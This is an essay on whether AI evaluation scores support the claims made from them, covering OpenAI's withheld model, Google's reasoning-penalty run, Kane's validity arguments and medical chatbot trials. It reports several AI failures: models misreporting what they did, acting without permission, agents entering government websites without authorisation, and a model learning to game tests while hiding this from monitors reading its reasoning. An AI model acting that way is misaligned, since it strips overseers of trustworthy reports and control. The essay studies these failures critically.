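In September 2026, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was better than its predecessors at much of what customers want. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that it wrote better and could complete more challenging tasks without human help. But it did poorly on alignment tests. It was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It was also more prone to push ahead with tasks without asking permission, and it sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

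These faults may be closely related to the model's strengths. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Associated Press). An agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle will finish more jobs, but people put some obstacles there on purpose. A benchmark that scores only finished jobs would reward the agent for getting past those too.

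OpenAI had promised in 2025 to treat deception as a possible reason to block a launch, and it did so with GPT-6.1 Astra. The researchers who raised concerns about that model could point to its poor test results, whereas the testers of GPT-4o had only an impression. Because deception had a score, the company could weigh one measured quality against another. The decision therefore does not show that vague doubts now outweigh good test results.

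OpenAI also had other reasons for caution. A week earlier it had paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and, in some cases, entered government websites without authorisation. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the day after the announcement. Outsiders cannot tell how much weight OpenAI would have given the test results without these other reasons.

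It is also hard to check whether the decision was right. When a company releases a bad model, as OpenAI did in April 2025, users soon find its faults. But nobody can observe what a withheld model would have done if released, just as nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed a court date. The delay probably did customers little harm, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

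Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for the decision but objects that a private company made it alone. The company chose the tests, set the standard and decided whether the model met it. The same people could have accepted the results, and outsiders might never have known how close the decision was. An outside body with the power to stop a release would reduce that conflict of interest, but it would also need tests that measure the right things.

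### A penalty that changed what a model wrote

Any developer that must pass deception tests has an incentive to train its models to do well on them. A lower deception score could then mean that a model has become either more honest or better at hiding what it does. Google accidentally found an example of the second.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Safety researchers read this text for signs of deception or cheating, but it is not a complete record of how the model reached its answer. For *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), Anthropic researchers slipped hints about the answer into questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned doing so only about 25% of the time.

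In October 2026, Google described a small training run, separate from any production model, that penalized taking shortcuts, such as writing code that passes the tests without solving the problem. Google had accidentally applied this penalty to the model's written reasoning, so the model could avoid it either by giving up the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report.

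| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

The solutions indicate that the model was getting worse, but someone who read only the reasoning would have seen fewer and fewer references to shortcuts and concluded that it was improving. If shortcuts increased in line with those features, every 100 shortcuts at the start would have become 126 by the end, and the number the model took without mentioning them would have risen from about 11 to 46.

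In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, the model wrote about shortcuts roughly as often at the end as at the start. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording, although the runs were small and Google had not designed them as an experiment. OpenAI researchers had reported a similar effect in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), where penalising a model for writing about its plans to cheat taught it to cheat without writing about them.

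Google's result is a closed proxy failure, because training against the indicator made the indicator worse. It is not pruning, because Google removed nothing and could still read everything the model wrote. The 11.2% of shortcuts that the model did not mention at the start are better described as an open failure, because the reasoning was incomplete before the penalty could affect it.

The OpenAI and Google cases therefore need different remedies. Giving more weight to the GPT-4o testers' impressions could have helped, because nobody had trained the model to please those testers. In Google's run, more weight on the reasoning would have made matters worse, especially if that meant a larger penalty. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Dragan and Popa (2026) present the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

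Google also examined the model's solutions, which are slower to interpret than a count of suspicious words, and so discovered that the model was taking more shortcuts. If it had pruned its measures to the word count alone, the run would have looked like a success.

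## Writing down the argument from score to conclusion

An organisation deciding which slow, costly measures to keep needs to know what each one is for. The American testing researcher Michael Kane proposed a way to work this out in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation* (1990). Anyone who wants to draw a conclusion from a score first writes down every step of reasoning between the two, then looks for evidence about the steps most likely to be wrong.

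Kane was responding to a problem very like proxy pruning. The professional standards explained how to collect each kind of validity evidence but gave little guidance on which kinds a particular test needed, so researchers could choose whatever was convenient. Kane warned that, in the worst case, they would pick one "easy" kind and treat it as a complete answer.

### The steps behind a placement test

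Kane's example is a college that uses an algebra test to decide which new students can start calculus and which should take a remedial algebra course first. He calls the reasoning from the score to the decision the interpretive argument, and the case for believing that reasoning the validity argument. In later work he described four main links, which fit the example as follows.

| Link | What the college assumes | How it could be wrong |
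|---|---|---|
| Scoring: from answers to a score | The answer key is right and the marking is consistent | The key contains mistakes |
| Generalisation: from one score to the student's usual score | Similar questions on another day would give about the same result | The test is too short |
| Extrapolation: from the test to the calculus course | Students who can answer short algebra questions can also use algebra within a longer problem | Calculus needs skills that the test leaves out |
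| Decision: from ability to a course | The cut-off is in the right place, and the remedial course helps those who take it | The remedial course teaches algebra badly |

The placement system assumes that the remedial course is good. If it isn't, the system will fail even with a perfect test. Kane points out that people often leave such assumptions unstated. The college could check this one by letting some students just below the cut-off take calculus anyway and seeing how they do.

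A written argument also makes pruning easier to notice. Suppose the department in the teaching review had written that good survey ratings predict how students do in their next course, and had listed its yearly comparison as the evidence. If it then cancelled the comparison, the claim would have no support, and someone would have to withdraw it or find another way to defend it.

### Adapting the method to AI

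In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) developed a similar approach for AI evaluation. It starts from the claim, because the same score may support one conclusion and not another. People making a claim should first say whether it concerns something they can measure directly, such as accuracy on questions from one textbook, or a construct such as reasoning. They should then compare the claim with what the benchmark tested, and look for evidence that justifies going from the test result to the claim.

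The framework sorts this evidence into five kinds:

- **Content validity:** the test covers the relevant material.
- **Criterion validity:** scores agree with an accepted outside measure, or predict one.
- **Construct validity:** scores reflect the intended ability and not something else.
- **External validity:** the result holds in other settings.
- **Consequential validity:** acting on the scores has the intended effects.

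Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, the larger set of science questions that includes GPQA Diamond. The modest claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry mainly needs evidence that GPQA covers those subjects well and that the result holds on similar tests. A claim about answering scientific questions in general also needs a comparison with something like real graduate exams. A claim that the model can reason in general needs evidence that GPQA scores rise and fall with scores on other reasoning tests and do not mostly reflect memorised facts. Experts wrote the questions, which supports the modest claim, but the original GPQA paper did not provide the evidence for the broader ones.

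Writing down the argument gives a benchmark's author a lot of work, including mapping the topics covered, trying other question formats and comparing scores with outside measures. But the author is not responsible for every conclusion that others draw. A company that cites GPQA as evidence of reasoning has to defend that claim itself. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025) reduces the method to asking what someone is claiming, what they tested and whether the two match.

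Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, follow Kane more closely and show how the method can narrow a conclusion without discarding a benchmark. On ImageNet, the best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and many researchers took this as progress in classifying images generally. When another team collected new photographs in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse, but their ranking stayed the same. The scoring was also generous, because only one of a model's five guesses had to be right. For a picture of a miniature schnauzer, a model could guess "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" and get full marks. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet is good evidence of which models classify images better, but poor evidence of how often a model will be right elsewhere.

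They also examine a case where the scores were low. In 2017, researchers submitted 160 models to predict how teenagers' lives would turn out, using data from a 15-year survey of American families. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. Interviews with 40 of the children and their families turned up relevant facts that the survey had missed. One child with surprisingly good grades, for example, had strong support from people outside her immediate family. The scores therefore support only the conclusion that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, not the broader one that people's lives are inherently unpredictable.

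### Who has used it

Much of the detailed work so far examines other people's tests. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) used Salaudeen and colleagues' framework to judge 19 studies of abilities and tendencies, such as deception and self-copying, that could help AI systems escape human control. Three of the researchers rated each study separately and settled disagreements by majority vote. No study had high external validity, often because the experiments took place in artificial settings. Uuk and colleagues called loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the event.

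Some benchmark authors write such arguments for their own work. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) separates four possible uses of its results, including finding faulty questions and drawing conclusions about a model's behaviour, and explains that evidence for one use does not validate the others. However, *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) finds that construct validity has received limited attention in AI evaluation.

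### From medical exams to helping the public

Suppose a company says that its chatbot passes medical exams and will therefore help people decide what to do when they feel ill. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that tested the steps in this argument. The researchers gave each of 1,298 people in the UK up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose one of five actions, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance.

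Three doctors wrote the scenarios and agreed on the best action for each. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group whose members used whatever they would normally use at home, most often a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each of the four groups produced 600 responses.

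| Step in the argument | What has to be true | What Bean and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| From exam answers to medical knowledge | The model does well across the relevant topics | The models mostly reached the 60% pass mark on 236 exam questions about the same conditions |
| From exam questions to everyday cases | The model recognises the conditions in a description of ordinary life | Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time |
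| From written cases to conversations | People give the model the important facts and understand its advice | Fewer than 34.5% of responses from people using the models named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% chose the right action |
| From conversations to offering the chatbot | People do better with it than without it | They were no better at choosing an action and worse at naming conditions |

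The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If 33% of chatbot users' responses named one, about 46% of the control group's would have.

The conversations show where the information was lost. A relevant condition came up in roughly 69% of them, well below the 95% the models achieved with the full scenario. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 began with an incomplete description of the problem. But the larger loss came later, when participants failed to pick out the right condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right. Of the conditions participants finally listed, 38.7% were right, which is little better than choosing at random from the models' suggestions.

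The models could also be inconsistent. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

Exam scores were a poor guide to these results. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions about a condition, while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded on the matching scenario. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) describes a related problem, in which each inference may look sound but together they do not support the whole claim. In these scenarios, the models had the medical knowledge and the participants had all the symptoms in front of them, but together they usually missed the answer.

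The trial also has a weakness, because the participants were not ill. Someone with real chest pain might describe it more carefully, or might panic and leave out more. The models are also old by now, since Bean and colleagues collected the data between August and October 2024. Newer chatbots may ask better questions and give clearer advice, so we cannot infer from these numbers how much they help the public. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will also do better.

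Users with some training can get much better results. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a later randomised trial with 68 medical students. Those who used a language model named the correct diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those who did not. Medical students probably know better than untrained users which symptoms matter and which suggestions to ignore. But the two trials also used different cases, so we cannot tell how much of the difference comes from training.

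### Microsoft's simulated cases

In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question a simulated patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis, instead of receiving all the facts at once. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system was right in 83% of very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while doctors with reference materials were right in 36%. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

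| | Exam questions | Microsoft's study | Bean and colleagues' trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A written case | A simulated case | A volunteer with a written scenario |
| Who decides which facts to collect or mention | The author of the question | The AI system | The volunteer |
| Who gives the final answer | The AI system | The AI system | The volunteer |

Microsoft's test includes part of a doctor's work that exam questions leave out. It also estimates the cost of the diagnostic tests ordered, which would expose a system that found the answer by ordering every test. But the comparison with doctors is less impressive than it looks. Dmytro Syzov (2026), on the Ukrainian site Internetua, notes that the doctors were generalists working alone, whereas specialists or teams usually handle such difficult cases. He adds that much of the improvement came from stronger underlying models, and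 that Microsoft's system for coordinating them added a further gain.

Nobody in Microsoft's study had to describe their own symptoms or act on the advice, so the result cannot address the gap that Bean and colleagues found. Their trial also gives a reason to be wary of simulated patients. When they replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. It also did well on different scenarios from the ones people did well on.

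EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish whether patients would end up healthier. Park Jung-min (2026) reported for the Korean news site iNews24 that Microsoft is working with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston on a study with real patients.

### Is it worth the effort?

Writing and testing a full argument can take years. Freiesleben and Zezulka admit that their method demands a lot of researchers, and that even stating the intended conclusion precisely can be difficult. *Advancing Contemporary Validity Theory and Practice*, from NCIEA, an American organisation that advises on educational testing, adds that validation is never complete and that it is unclear how to weigh different pieces of evidence.

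Supporters reply that the method saves work by showing which studies matter. In *Validity argument for language assessment*, Chapelle (2012) draws on her experience of building such an argument for a language test and describes the method as two simple steps, stating what the scores should mean and then judging whether that is plausible. She says that examining each inference identifies the essential research. Salaudeen and colleagues also recommend matching the effort to the possible harm, so a claim about medical triage needs much stronger evidence than one about puzzle games.

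Testing the weakest link can also be fairly cheap. Bean and colleagues paid participants £2.25 each, or about £2,900 for all 1,298. The work of seven doctors and the researchers must have cost far more, but a company planning to offer medical advice to millions of people could easily afford a trial like this.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, the American testing specialist Gregory Cizek objects to the idea of validity behind these arguments. He contends that the word covers two incompatible questions, what a score means and whether people should use it for a particular purpose. In the medical example, a high exam score could accurately reflect medical knowledge and still be a bad reason to release a chatbot. Kane, like Freiesleben and Zezulka, separates the decision from the earlier links, which deals with much of this problem even if people keep using one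 word for both questions.

### When the argument becomes a checklist

People can prune the argument itself. Salaudeen and colleagues insist that validity is a process, not a checklist, and they describe five kinds of it. But Uuk and colleagues kept only three, leaving out criterion and consequential validity. Uuk and colleagues then turned each study's ratings into a single label and combined the labels into a verdict for each ability. A reader who sees only "weakly plausible" learns very little about what the studies did.

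These verdicts also depend on how strict the raters are. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence that models understand their own situation as "weakly implausible". The rating became "highly implausible" with stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" with more generous scoring. A grid of ratings can make such judgments look more exact than they are.

The written framework at least lets outsiders see the pruning. Anyone can compare the three kinds of validity with the original five and ask about the missing two. Uuk and colleagues also published their scoring rules and explained how their verdicts change under different rules. A company that only announces that its model is safe gives critics much less to examine.

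### Standards without enforcement

Psychology's experience suggests that advising researchers to validate their measures is not enough to make them do it. In 1990, Kane quoted a 1961 complaint that validity was "universally praised, but the good works done in its name are remarkably few". According to *Comparison of Two Approaches to Interpretive Use Arguments*, the professional standards now recommend an argument-based approach. Yet most of the studies in the Eyes Test review reported no validity evidence. Research assessment has a similar problem with its declarations against impact factors.

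AI evaluation also has plenty of advice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) collected 730 recommendations from 52 studies and identified reporting as a weak area. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives examples of wording that fits what a trial can and cannot show. But advice on what to report cannot show whether a reporting requirement would change what researchers do.

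Some evidence on that question comes from medicine, where many journals endorse CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials. Turner and colleagues (2012) reviewed evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT looked more complete on 25 of 27 measures, but only five of the differences were statistically significant, and few of the evaluations accounted for other differences between the journals. CONSORT probably improves reporting somewhat, but a complete report can still describe a bad trial.

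Requiring researchers to commit in advance may do more. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) examined 55 large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only two of the 25 published later did, after researchers had begun to register their main outcomes publicly before the trial. Other things changed over the same period, including the standard treatments that new ones had to beat, so registration may explain only part of the fall. But registration makes it harder for researchers to choose whichever outcome looks best after seeing the results.

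An AI company could likewise publish its claim, and the test that would support it, before seeing any scores. Bean and colleagues registered the design and analysis of their trial in advance. They also disclosed that they later added tests of the models alone, to help explain why people using the models had done so badly.
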